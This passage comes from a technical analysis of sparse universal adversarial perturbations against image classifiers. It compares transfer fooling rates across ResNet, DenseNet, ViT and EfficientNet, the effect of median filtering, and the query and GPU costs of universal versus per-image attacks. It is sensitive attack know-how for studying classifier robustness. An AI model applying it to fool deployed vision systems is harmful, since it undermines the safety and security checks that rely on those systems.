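| ViT | 98.3% | 77.3% | 63.7% | – | 10.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 76.7% | 75.8% | 41.0% | 29.8% | – |

The perturbation computed for Inception v3 fooled ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and ViT more often than the perturbations computed for those networks did. The perturbation for EfficientNet-B3 fooled its own network on only 15.2% of images but fooled ResNet-101 on 76.7%. Kuvshinova and colleagues say that the perturbations for the EfficientNets look like white noise, so ResNet-101 may have been fooled this often simply because it is sensitive to noise.

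The choice of pixels still has some effect, because fooling rates on ResNet-101 ranged from 76.0% to 98.3% depending on the source network. The claim of high transferability holds mainly for the ResNets, DenseNet-161 and Inception v3. Transferred perturbations fooled the transformers and EfficientNets on 8.6% to 40.6% of images, apart from the 58.3% in the table.

Median filtering gives another reason for caution. A 3×3 filter reduced the fooling rate from 37.1% to 17.3% on EfficientNet-B0 and from 15.2% to 9.1% on EfficientNet-B3, as expected if it removes scattered pixels. On DenseNet-161, however, the fooling rate rose from 89.1% to 95.3%. The filter should remove most of the perturbation, so this network may be failing on the filtered images for some other reason.

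Newer per-image methods could improve the search. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes Gradient-guided Random Search, an attack that uses the gradient to propose which pixels to add and remove, and the loss to decide whether to keep the change. It is more cautious about adding pixels than removing them, because the gradient predicts a new pixel's benefit less reliably than it measures the contribution of one already changed. An attacker could use the same search with a loss summed over many images, as Croce and colleagues did for universal patches. This would test the real effect of large changes, which TPower's linear model only approximates.

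### What one perturbation saves

In a universal attack, the attacker does the work before seeing the image. The next table compares this one-time work with the work that per-image attacks require. The results are not directly comparable because the networks, pixel budgets and goals differ.

| Attack | Access | Images needed beforehand | One-off cost | Cost per further image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
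| SparseFool, per image | white-box | none | none | 8 seconds | 100% on ResNet-101, about 115 pixels |
| Sparse-RS, per image | scores | none | none | 737 queries | 97.6% on VGG, 50 pixels |
| Patch-RS, per image, targeted | scores | none | none | 22,912 queries | 72.7% on VGG, 40×40 patch |
| Patch-RS, universal, targeted | scores | up to 300 | 3 million queries | none | 70.8% on VGG, 50×50 patch |
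| PGD patch, universal, targeted | white-box | 200 | 200,000 gradients | none | 99.6% on VGG, 50×50 patch |
| DEceit, universal | labels | 20,000 per trial | 51 million queries | none | 65.7% on VGG-16, 5,000 pixels |
| TPower, universal | white-box | 256, plus 5,000 for tuning | 85 GPU hours | none | 94.6% on ResNet-101, up to 5% of pixels |

The universal and per-image versions of Patch-RS give the closest comparison, because both are targeted and they have the same access and similar success rates. Finding the universal patch takes as many queries as finding about 130 per-image patches, so it needs fewer queries in total when attacking more images than that. The universal patch also works at any position, but it covers 56% more pixels.

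For untargeted attacks, an attacker has to fool far more images before a universal perturbation saves queries. DEceit's 51 million queries would be enough for about 69,000 average runs of Sparse-RS, which changes only 50 pixels and succeeds far more often. However, Sparse-RS needs the classifier's scores, while DEceit needs only its labels.

Most of TPower's cost is tuning. Kuvshinova and colleagues used 765 GPU hours for nine networks, or 85 hours per network, to try 180 combinations of settings. At eight seconds per image, SparseFool could attack about 38,000 images in that time. A single combination took about 28 minutes on average, which equals roughly 210 images, so an attacker who already knows good settings recovers the cost quickly. (These times come from different graphics cards, so the numbers are only rough.)

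Query totals also don't show when the queries happen. Per-image attackers need access to the target model, or to a good substitute, once they have the image they want to attack. A finished universal perturbation can be applied to new images without that access, so limiting queries at that stage doesn't stop the attack. However, the attacker can't adapt the pixels when the perturbation fails on a particular image.
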